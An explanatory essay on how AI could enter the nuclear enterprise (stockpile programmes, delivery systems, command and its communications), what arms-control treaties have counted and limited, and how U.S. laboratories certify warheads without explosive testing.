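# The nuclear enterprise and AI: warheads, delivery systems, and command and control as separate subjects of arms control

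## The nuclear enterprise and its four layers

A nuclear enterprise is everything a state uses to build, maintain, deliver and control nuclear weapons. It includes the warheads and the factories that make them, the missiles and aircraft that carry them, the submarines, silos and air bases that house those missiles and aircraft, the sensors and radio links that connect the forces to a national leader, and the people who work in every part. Nine states have one. The United States publishes far more about its own than the other eight do about theirs, so outsiders know the American one best.

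Such an enterprise runs on computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin (2025) argues that machine learning, the dominant form of artificial intelligence (AI), is one more way of programming a computer, so AI could be used wherever computers already are. His examples range from autocomplete in a staff officer's word processor, which is harmless, to the decision to launch, where he thinks the use of AI is absurd on its face. Most serious proposals fall somewhere between, and a government that wants to limit some of them, by treaty or by its own rules, has to specify which part of the enterprise it means.

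### One warhead, from the laboratory to a launch order

The W88 is a warhead for American submarine-launched missiles. It entered the national weapons stockpile in late 1988. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency of the Department of Energy, maintains it through eight sites, by the Department of Defense's count: three laboratories, four manufacturing sites and a test site in Nevada.

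Routine inspections of the W88 warhead found age-related problems, and a programme called Alteration 370 was set up to fix them. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) defines an alteration as a material change that does not change a weapon's operational capability. Even this modest change took more than a decade. According to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, development engineering began in 2012 and the first unit was finished in July 2021. The last unit left the production line in November 2025, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *As W88 production ends, Sandia looks to next phase*. Sandia designs the non-nuclear components and integrates the weapon as a whole. Its staff will now assess the W88's condition every year and support the rebuilding of units removed from the stockpile for inspection.

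NNSA then transports the finished warhead to the Navy, which is part of the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in recent official documents). The Navy keeps custody for most of the weapon's life. A Trident II D5 missile, the delivery vehicle, carries the warhead, and an Ohio-class submarine, the platform, carries the missile.

While the submarine is on patrol, other people plan how its missiles would be used. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* sets out the sequence. U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, works with regional commands to nominate and choose targets. Engineers at the Defense Intelligence Agency estimate how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion, and planners match weapons to targets. If satellites and radars detect missiles in flight, a senior commander judges whether an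 attack is under way and reports to the President over an emergency conference line. Only the President can authorise a launch. The order then travels from a command centre to the submarine, through a relay aircraft if necessary, and the crew carries it out. Lin points out that in every known arrangement, in any country, a human chain of command stands between the leader's order and the ignition of a missile's engines.

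### Rival ways of dividing it

There is no agreed description of the nuclear enterprise, and even the name varies. The Department of Defense uses "nuclear enterprise" mainly for its own forces, bases, infrastructure and personnel, while "Nuclear Security Enterprise" means NNSA's laboratories and plants. Sandia uses the latter term for the bodies that rebuilt the W88.

Lin divides the nuclear enterprise into four kinds of object: explosive devices, the vehicles that deliver them, the platforms that support the vehicles, and the command, control and communications infrastructure that connects the other three.

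Congress divides the nuclear enterprise by what it wants to oversee. Section 492 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Biennial assessment and report on the delivery platforms for nuclear weapons*, requires four senior officials to assess every type of delivery platform and the command and control system in each even-numbered year. Section 492a requires a broader report from the President, covering plans for the weapons stockpile, the weapons complex (the laboratories, plants and workforce), the delivery systems, and the command and control system, with a ten-year budget estimate for all four. Lin also lists four items, but separates the missile from the submarine, which section 492a puts under one heading, and omits the factories, which section 492a lists separately from the warheads.

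Both treat command as a single item. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, objects to this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), complaining that people use the word "enterprise" for two things without distinguishing them. Nuclear command and control (NC2), which he calls the ways, is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which he calls the means, is the equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel through which that authority takes effect.

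Official usage supports his point. Shanahan attributes to NC2 the same five functions, including decision-making, that the Department of Defense's chapter attributes to NC3. Section 492a uses the term "command and control system", while another provision of federal law, on govinfo, has Strategic Command assess modernisation under nearly the same four headings but calls the last one the "nuclear command, control, and communications system".

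The confusion between NC2 and NC3 matters because AI does not enter both in the same way. Lin imagines a chain with no people in it, which starts with raw satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, so a promise of human control over the decision is technically kept, but the leader knows about the attack only from the machine's output. In that case AI has taken over NC3 but is absent from NC2. Putting both under a single "command" heading hides this difference, which is most of what people worry about.

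The case for keeping the other splits is weaker. The Department of Defense defines a delivery system as the platform and the vehicle together, and the same armed service operates both. Warheads and the plants that make them also share an owner, and an AI model of how a warhead ages serves both the stockpile and the plants. Merging those pairs and dividing command leaves four layers.

| Layer | In Lin's list | In section 492a | Who runs it in the United States | For the W88 |
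|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile programmes | Explosive devices | Stockpile; weapons complex | NNSA | Sandia, Pantex and the other sites |
| Delivery systems | Vehicles; platforms | Delivery systems | Navy and Air Force | Trident II D5 missile; Ohio-class submarine |
| NC2 | No separate item | Command and control system | The President | The decision to launch |
| NC3 | Command, control and communications infrastructure | Command and control system | Strategic Command, with the services and defence agencies | Sensors, command centres, relay aircraft |

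The column of owners simplifies how responsibility is divided. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes Strategic Command as the operational commander of NC3, but the military departments and several defence agencies manage the equipment. By Shanahan's count, the Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems. Warheads and missiles also have to fit each other, and a joint committee of the Departments of Defense and Energy exists to ensure that they do. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Council* describes this committee, whose six voting members include the head of NNSA and the commander of Strategic Command. Some systems, such as satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, do not fit in any single layer.

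Other countries divide the work among organisations differently. Britain's Defence Nuclear Enterprise is a partnership that includes the Royal Navy, the warhead establishment AWE and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, with the firms that build and maintain the submarines as industrial partners. The National Audit Office's *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) lists submarines, the reactors that propel them, missiles and warheads. Reactors are listed separately because British policy rests on having at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times; in the four-layer scheme they are part of the platform. The authority to order nuclear use seems to vary much less between countries. Wellerstein (2020) found that it appears to rest with a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed state. The four functions therefore probably exist in all of these states, but they may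 not be Performed by four distinct organisations. Shanahan thinks the lines between nuclear and other military systems blur even more in some other nuclear-armed states than in the United States.

### Always and never

All four layers serve the same two requirements. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President has authorised it, and never in any other circumstances. An article in War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" and describes the problem in terms of launch rather than detonation: weapons should always be launched when a legitimate authority orders it and never without such an order. The two requirements conflict because deterrence seems to need certain retaliation even after a surprise attack, but arrangements that make retaliation more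 certain, such as faster procedures or more people with the power to act, also create more ways for a launch to happen by mistake.

American engineers have set numerical limits for the requirement that a warhead never detonate prematurely. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident, such as an aircraft crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million. Designers meet these limits partly with switches called stronglinks, which block the firing circuit until they receive a unique pattern of pulses. The weapon does not store this pattern, which signals human intent, so a person has to enter it. Other components, called weaklinks, are designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the stronglinks give way. Safety is a separate goal from reliability because it concerns how things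 fail rather than what must work.

"Always" has its arithmetic as well. Planners calculate the chance that a weapon will do the intended damage by multiplying four probabilities:

damage expectancy = weapon system reliability × pre-launch survivability × probability of penetrating defences × probability of damage

The reliability term comes from tests of the warhead and its delivery system. Pre-launch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike, which for a W88 depends on whether the submarine stays hidden. A hypothetical weapon with a value of 0.9 for each of the four terms has a damage expectancy of about 0.66.

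The formula leaves out whether the order arrives and whether it was justified. A weapon could score 0.99 on every factor and still fail "always" because a radio link was dead. If a president believed a false alarm, launching a weapon that had passed every safety test would still break the spirit of "never". These are failures of NC3 and NC2, for which nobody has published anything like a one-in-a-billion standard. AI in early warning or decision support would make them more or less likely.

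### The kinds of AI that matter

A machine-learning program is trained on examples instead of following rules written out by programmers. During training, it adjusts a large set of internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. It then applies those parameters to new inputs. Lin therefore warns that people generally cannot tell from the parameters why the program produced a particular output, and that they can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth, an independent fact to check it against.

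Pattern recognition is the oldest and broadest use of AI. A program learns to tell a missile plume from sunlight on cloud, a worn bearing from a sound one, or an authorised technician's walk from a stranger's. Every such program has a threshold, and changing it trades missed detections against false alarms. In missile warning, this is a small-scale version of the always/never tension, because a lower threshold misses fewer real attacks but reports more attacks that aren't happening.

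A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow physics simulation. Scientists run the full simulation many times, train a model on the results, and then use it to estimate cases they have not run. The model is reliable only for cases close to those it was trained on. The Federation of American Scientists reports a related practice at NNSA, where staff use AI to build computer replicas of existing weapons, called "digital twins", to study ageing and performance. The Federation considers such work less operationally risky than AI in early warning, but cautions that a poorly secured model could leak technical data about weapons.

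Language models can write summaries, assessments and recommendations. They sometimes confabulate, or present false content with confidence, and readers under stress may believe them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity. His other worry applies however good the models are. An analyst far from the nuclear forces may use a language model for a routine assessment, and the result may reach a nuclear planner with no label showing where it came from.

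Agents are AI systems, now usually built on language models, that act across networks with little supervision. Shanahan treats them as a separate danger because enforcing limits on what an agent does is much harder than giving it a task.

It is hard to tell how much of this is already in use. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures, but the Federation of American Scientists states that simpler forms already operate in early-warning sensors. In testimony of 17 March 2026, included in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. Correll made the remark under the heading of NC3, but data analysis at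 a headquarters could mean anything from sorting logistics records to interpreting radar tracks. The testimony therefore shows that the command uses AI, but not where.

### Six marks of a less risky use

Lin offers six criteria for judging a proposed use. A use of AI in the nuclear enterprise is less risky to the extent that it has:

1. Low stakes: a mistake costs little.
2. A commercial analogue: civilian firms already do something similar, so there is experience to draw on.
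3. Time for review: people can examine the output before anyone acts on it.
4. Ground truth: someone can check whether the output was right.
5. Separability: the rest of the system, and the people in it, can carry on competently if the AI fails.
6. Means to contain failure: people can recognise the worst outcomes and stop them independently of the AI.

Predictive maintenance does well on almost all of them. A program estimates when a part of a missile or aircraft will fail so that technicians can replace it just beforehand, as airlines do. Technicians have days to inspect the part and can check the prediction on a test bench. If the software breaks down, they go back to replacing parts on a fixed schedule, and ordinary inspections catch some of its errors. Lin describes the likely cost of a mistake as minor inconvenience, which is a little too low for an old force. According to Correll's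 testimony in the National Institute for Public Policy collection, the Minuteman III land-based missile first went on duty more than fifty years ago with a planned service life of ten, and its suppliers struggle with obsolete parts. A program that overlooked the same fault in many missiles would weaken the assurance that they will always work when ordered. Also, if technicians discard a part early and never test it, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

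Real-time target selection, in which a program picks targets during a conflict for immediate attack, does badly. The stakes are extremely high, and no commercial activity closely resembles it. Lin's main objection is that the decision must be made at once, which leaves people too little time to review it properly. Ground truth is partial at best, because an analyst may later establish that an object was a missile launcher, but no measurement shows that attacking it was the right choice. Separability is doubtful because the program is used for its speed, which human staff could not match if they had to replace it. Little can be done to contain a failure once a weapon is in flight. Lin notes that a system able to disable missiles after an accidental launch would be less dangerous than one without that ability, but adds that this is not an argument for letting AI launch them.

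Lin warns that the criteria are "incommensurate", meaning that they share no common scale, so nobody can work out how much review time would make up for a lack of ground truth. He advises checking which criteria a use satisfies and considering it more sensible the more it satisfies. That works for maintenance and real-time targeting, which are at opposite extremes. It works less well for uses in between, because counting the criteria gives each the same weight and so reintroduces a common scale. Selecting targets in peacetime, months ahead, allows ample review and can revert to human planners, so it satisfies more criteria than real-time targeting, even though a wrong target in a finished war plan could kill as many people.

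## What arms-control treaties have counted and limited

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until February 2026. It counted a W88 warhead on a missile in a submarine's launch tube, but not the same warhead in a storage bunker. Russia could check the number of warheads on the missile but had no way to check the number in the bunker. Negotiators have mostly limited objects that the other side can find and count, so arms control has concentrated on delivery systems and has affected warheads and command and control only indirectly.

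### Launchers, missiles and bombers

SALT I (1972), the first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, froze the number of launchers: silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and tubes for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Satellites could photograph silos under construction and submarines in the shipyard. The agreement did not limit spare missiles in storage or the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. The United States also opposed limits on multiple-warhead missiles because it led in them at the time and did not want to give up that lead. Both governments continued fitting several warheads to one missile without violating the agreement.

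The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to police than a ceiling because finding a single forbidden missile proves a violation, without a full count. The ban covered only the missiles and their launchers. Ships and aircraft could still carry missiles of the same range, and each country could remove and keep a missile's warhead before destroying the missile.

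Inspectors had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed, although the two missiles looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, which were arranged differently. They stress that such verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, and that nobody can yet offer such measurements for an AI system.

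START I (1991) brought regular inspections and more precise definitions. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, the official text, counts each deployed missile and its launcher as one unit and limits the total throw-weight of a country's missiles to 3,600 metric tons. Throw-weight is the load a missile can send towards its target, so the treaty limited capacity as well as number. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, START I did not count warheads directly but attributed a certain number to each missile and bomber.

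For missiles, New START replaced the assigned figure with the real one. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect one warhead each on the way down. The treaty text published by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets three ceilings for each country:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs, together with the nuclear warheads "counted for" deployed heavy bombers;
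- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed.

One object could count towards all three ceilings and another towards none.

| Object | Towards 700 | Towards 800 | Towards 1,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine tube holding a Trident II with four W88s | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Empty submarine tube | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trident II in a depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W88 in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployed heavy bomber, whatever its load | 1 | 1 | 1 |

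The treaty did not count submarines themselves. To meet the ceilings, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each Ohio-class boat and kept all fourteen boats. The treaty did not cap spare missiles in depots because, as the Arms Control Association explains, they matter less when the launchers that could fire them are limited. It also prohibited systems for reloading a launcher rapidly.

The bomber rule, which counts each heavy bomber as one warhead, departs furthest from the actual number of warheads. A force exactly at the ceilings could have 400 ICBMs carrying one warhead each, 240 SLBMs carrying 1,090 warheads between them, and 60 heavy bombers. That makes 700 delivery vehicles and 400 + 1,090 + 60 = 1,550 counted warheads. A B-52H bomber can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. If all 60 bombers carried that many, the force would actually have 400 + 1,090 + 1,200 = 2,690 warheads and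 still comply.

New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* criticizes the bomber-counting rule for making the treaty look more ambitious than it was. The treaty's supporters advertised a cut of a third. But a country already near the bottom of the range allowed by the previous treaty would have had to withdraw only about 150 warheads, less than nine per cent, and the bomber rule made it uncertain that deployed warheads would fall at all. The criticism is fair on the arithmetic, but American bombers normally stand on their bases with no nuclear weapons aboard, so a literal count on an ordinary day would give zero. Bombers also take hours to arrive and can turn back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack, so negotiators had reason to treat them leniently. Visibility therefore explains only part of what a treaty counts, because negotiators still bargain over how to count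 the things that can be seen.

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes the common pattern of these agreements as narrow scope and strong verification. Each typically covered one type of weapon or delivery system, with checks strict enough that two hostile governments felt less pressure to cheat first.

### Uncounted warheads and restricted tests

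No treaty has capped warheads in storage. The United States declared a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, well over twice the New START ceiling. Satellites cannot count warheads because they fit in a lorry and are usually kept indoors. Inspectors would have to enter the storage sites and take radiation measurements to tell warheads from dummies, and those measurements can reveal design secrets. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze the total number of warheads on both sides for a year. The United States wanted verification, Russia would not accept extra conditions, and the freeze never happened.

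Governments have restricted stockpile programmes by limiting explosive tests. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away because it shakes the ground and may release radioactive debris. Without testing a new warhead, designers have less evidence that it will work, so test limits favour designs close to those already tested, which laboratories can certify by calculation and non-nuclear experiment.

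The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes how treaties limited nuclear testing in steps. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground tests above 150 kilotons. Such a threshold constrains warhead design only loosely. Public estimates put the yield of the W88 warhead at about 450 kilotons, three times the limit, yet engineers developed it in the 1980s, when the United States was already observing the threshold, so they must have tested it at reduced yield.

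Checking the threshold was difficult too, because seismologists estimate a test's yield from the strength of its ground waves, which also depends on the surrounding rock. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as still stuck in the Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, and the treaty entered into force two years later.

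The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions. Its zero-yield standard prohibits any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The treaty would still allow subcritical experiments, in which no such reaction starts. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

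American law does not firmly bar nuclear testing either. A 1992 statute prohibits underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", and the Congressional Research Service notes that several have. That leaves a voluntary moratorium, which the United States has observed since 1992. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* holds that every signatory of the CTBT is legally bound to observe it. International law obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose, but only until that country makes clear it will not join. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, the Trump administration has declared that it will not seek ratification, so the obligation is at least open to dispute.

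The moratorium on nuclear testing is politically weaker than at any time since it began. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing because others were doing it. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion did not involve nuclear explosions at that time. InDepthNews reports that the United States also voted for the first time against the annual United Nations resolution commending the CTBT, which 172 countries supported. President Putin promised "reciprocal measures", according to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats.

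In February 2026, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, gave the administration's reasons, saying that the President had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria (quoted in Schneider's *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, 2026). Both countries deny this. AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026) reports that another official said the same month that the United States was ready to conduct low-yield tests of its own. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, thinks such tests would provide additional information but are not needed to maintain the stockpile, AFSA reports.

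Outsiders cannot confirm or rule out the accusation, because the alleged explosions are very small. The CTBT's monitoring network reliably detects explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The treaty provides on-site inspections for smaller ones, but Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) quotes Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, as saying that these are available only once the treaty is in force. The accuser and both accused countries are among those that must still ratify it before that can happen. Better sensors might help. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced an underground chemical explosion in Nevada, intended to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests.

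### Hotlines, notifications and satellites

No treaty has capped command posts or communication links, or prescribed who in a government may order a launch. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 came closest. It required each country to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American intelligence found a large Soviet radar far inland, near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The rule worked because buildings that large are visible in satellite photographs. It lapsed when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

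Otherwise, governments have agreed on how to behave towards each other. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, which has four main duties:

- each country maintains and improves its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use;
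- each informs the other at once of an accident or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation;
- each informs the other at once if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create a risk of nuclear war;
- each gives advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

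The clause on warning systems comes closest to the concerns that AI raises about NC3. It requires a government that suspects tampering to report it, but does not forbid the tampering. A corrupted sensor feed that looks normal would not trigger this duty, because the government would not notice the tampering.

A further agreement in 1988 required at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch, whatever its direction. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but promised to keep observing the 1988 agreement. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009.

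Arms-control treaties have also protected the means of verifying them. From SALT I onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, chiefly satellites, and not to deliberately hide forces from them. New START's version of this promise expired with the treaty, while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's remains in force but covers only the monitoring of tests. These clauses protect satellites as a means of verifying a treaty, so it is arguable whether they ever covered satellites used to warn of attack.

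Hotlines depend on people at both ends choosing to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The Quincy Institute recommends reviving the existing hotlines with Russia and China, a modest proposal that is probably the easiest of its recommendations to carry out.

### After New START

New START's verification had broken down before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2023 ended data exchanges too, although Moscow said it would respect the ceilings. In 2025 Putin offered to keep respecting them after the treaty expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary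 of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Any such deal would have run out in August. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, found in September that Washington had not engaged constructively with either Moscow or Beijing since the treaty expired.

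The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". It gives no date for the dialogue and mentions no limits on weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) adds that he thought the leaders' talks might bring a detailed discussion closer.

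CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on a single unnamed source, that American and Chinese officials discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories and that China raised the idea first. Such visits would not limit either side's weapons, but they would give each side some access to the other's stockpile programmes, which treaties have hardly opened to inspection.

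Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based approach in a world of three nuclear peers with unresolved disputes in several regions. The Arms Control Association proposes a simpler start: the five long-established nuclear powers would freeze their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and pledge to add no warheads to existing delivery systems. Satellites could check much of the freeze, but checking the pledge would require inspectors because satellites cannot see extra warheads under a nose cone, just as they could not in 1972.

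### Limits by number, activity and conduct

Delivery systems are the only layer that governments have limited mainly by number. For stockpile programmes, they have limited an activity, explosive testing. The 150-kiloton threshold applies to the yield of a test, not to the size of the stockpile. For NC2 and NC3, they have agreed almost entirely on conduct, and the means of checking it vary. The other side's radar can detect a missile launched without notice, but the 1971 duty to guard against unauthorised use has no outside check, so each government judges its own safeguards.

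## Stockpile programmes and the certification of warheads

American laboratories have judged their warheads without nuclear explosions since 1992. This judgement, called certification, is a formal technical finding that a warhead type is safe and will work as required. An AI error could do the most harm at this step of a stockpile programme, because nobody can check the answer by setting off a warhead. The rest of the layer consists of designing, producing, maintaining and dismantling warheads. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts NNSA's workforce for this work at about 60,000 people and requests $27.4 billion, 35 per cent more than the previous year's regular appropriation.

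### From inspection to production

In a step called surveillance, technicians take a few warheads of each type out of the stockpile, dismantle them and look for signs of ageing. Physicists then calculate how any changes would affect performance. Their main computer, El Capitan, has a peak speed of 1.8 quintillion calculations a second, according to NNSA's head (Williams 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). The laboratories check the calculations with experiments that produce no nuclear yield. At one Los Alamos facility, giant X-ray machines film mock materials as they implode. NNSA is also building two new sites in Nevada for subcritical experiments.

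Each year the laboratories combine this evidence to assess the whole stockpile. If a warhead has a problem, NNSA can replace some parts, as it did with the W88, rebuild the weapon to extend its life, or design a new one. NNSA is running seven modernisation programmes, and the newest warhead, the W93, should enter production in the mid-2030s. The plants make the components, assemble the warheads and take apart retired ones. They also make the coded locks inside some warheads, although those locks serve command and control.

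For three decades, most of this work was called "stockpile stewardship", meaning the use of science to maintain existing warheads. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that NNSA would now focus on weapons production. That change affects how risky it is to use AI in warhead work, because a method that is safe for maintaining an old warhead may not be safe for certifying a new one.

### Certification without explosive tests

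Until 1992, confidence in a warhead came from exploding examples underground and from the judgement of designers who had conducted many such tests. *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, explains that new designers also learned the trade from tests. The last American test was in 1992, and a designer who was thirty then is now sixty-four.

Congress and the President created the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993 to replace nuclear tests with computer models and non-nuclear experiments. Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) must write to the Secretary of Energy. According to a National Academies review requested by Congress, each director states whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing in the following year to keep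 it so. The annual assessment is therefore also a regular decision point on test policy.

In 2001 the laboratories began to use a common framework called "quantification of margins and uncertainties", which Livermore and Los Alamos set out in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. GAO found that NNSA had endorsed it as the principal method for assessing and certifying warheads. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed it in 2004 and noted that the laboratories needed it because the moratorium rules out direct experimental proof.

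The method resembles the safety margins that engineers use for bridges. Analysts divide the working of a warhead into steps that must all go right, which they call performance gates. For each gate they estimate a threshold, below which the step fails, and the performance they expect. They then calculate two quantities:

margin M = expected performance − failure threshold

uncertainty U = the combined uncertainty in the expected performance and in the threshold

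The ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, measures confidence. For example, if a hypothetical gate has a threshold of 100 and an expected performance of 130, in arbitrary units, the margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 15, the ratio is 30/15 = 2, so the step would succeed even if performance fell below the expected value by the full estimated uncertainty.

Now suppose that the 15 consists of 9 for gaps in the physics and 6 for differences between one manufactured part and another, and that the expected value of 130 came from a surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slow simulation. The surrogate has an error of up to 20 that nobody has noticed. The true uncertainty is therefore 9 + 6 + 20 = 35, and the true ratio is 30/35 = 0.86. The plausible range runs from 95 to 165, which includes failure. The warhead may still work, but the evidence no longer supports certifying it.

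| Invented case | Expected performance | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate error left out | 130 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Surrogate error of 20 included | 130 | 30 | 35 | 0.86 |
| Surrogate reads 12 too high; corrected value | 118 | 18 | 15 | 1.2 |
| First case, with the 9 and 6 combined as independent errors | 130 | 30 | 10.8 | 2.8 |

The third row shows a different kind of mistake, in which the surrogate is consistently optimistic and correcting it shrinks the margin itself. In the last row the warhead is unchanged, but analysts have combined the two uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, √(9² + 6²), instead of adding them. This is legitimate if the two errors are independent, and it raises the ratio from 2 to 2.8. The National Academies warn that simple addition may be invalid for complex systems, so a ratio means little unless its users know how the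 analysts arrived at U. A ratio of 2 also does not translate into a probability of success without further assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

The National Academies called the framework sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories had not identified all the gates and their margins, and that the framework depends on expert judgement, especially that of weapons designers. They were cautious about new warheads, saying that the laboratories could in principle certify a design without a nuclear test if it is sufficiently "close" to tested ones, using old test results, simulation and a more mature version of the framework. They told the laboratories to find ways of measuring closeness. Closeness also matters for surrogate models, which are reliable only near the cases they were trained on.

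### What the laboratories do with AI

Surrogate models are the best-established use of AI in stockpile programmes. The Department of Energy's *AI* says they dramatically speed up stockpile simulations. The Department is more tentative about manufacturing, surveillance and certification, where it is "exploring" AI and thinks it may be possible to field new weapons much sooner.

A surrogate's speed can make the estimate of U more thorough. To estimate U properly, analysts have to vary many inputs at once and see how the result changes. If each full simulation takes days, they can do only a few and may miss a combination of small defects that together cause a failure. A surrogate can try a very large number of combinations and identify the few that need a full simulation, leaving the final calculation to the established code.

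One of the few published speed-ups comes from materials research. Venado, a supercomputer that opened at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2024, spent its first year on unclassified science. One team used it to build machine-learning models of the forces between atoms, which can simulate how a material behaves. The laboratory reports that the team built each new model within 24 hours, and that the calculations would have taken weeks without Venado. The speed-up therefore reflects the computer as much as the AI, and it applies to building a model rather than assessing a warhead. Another project, described in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), used the machine to predict when materials fail.

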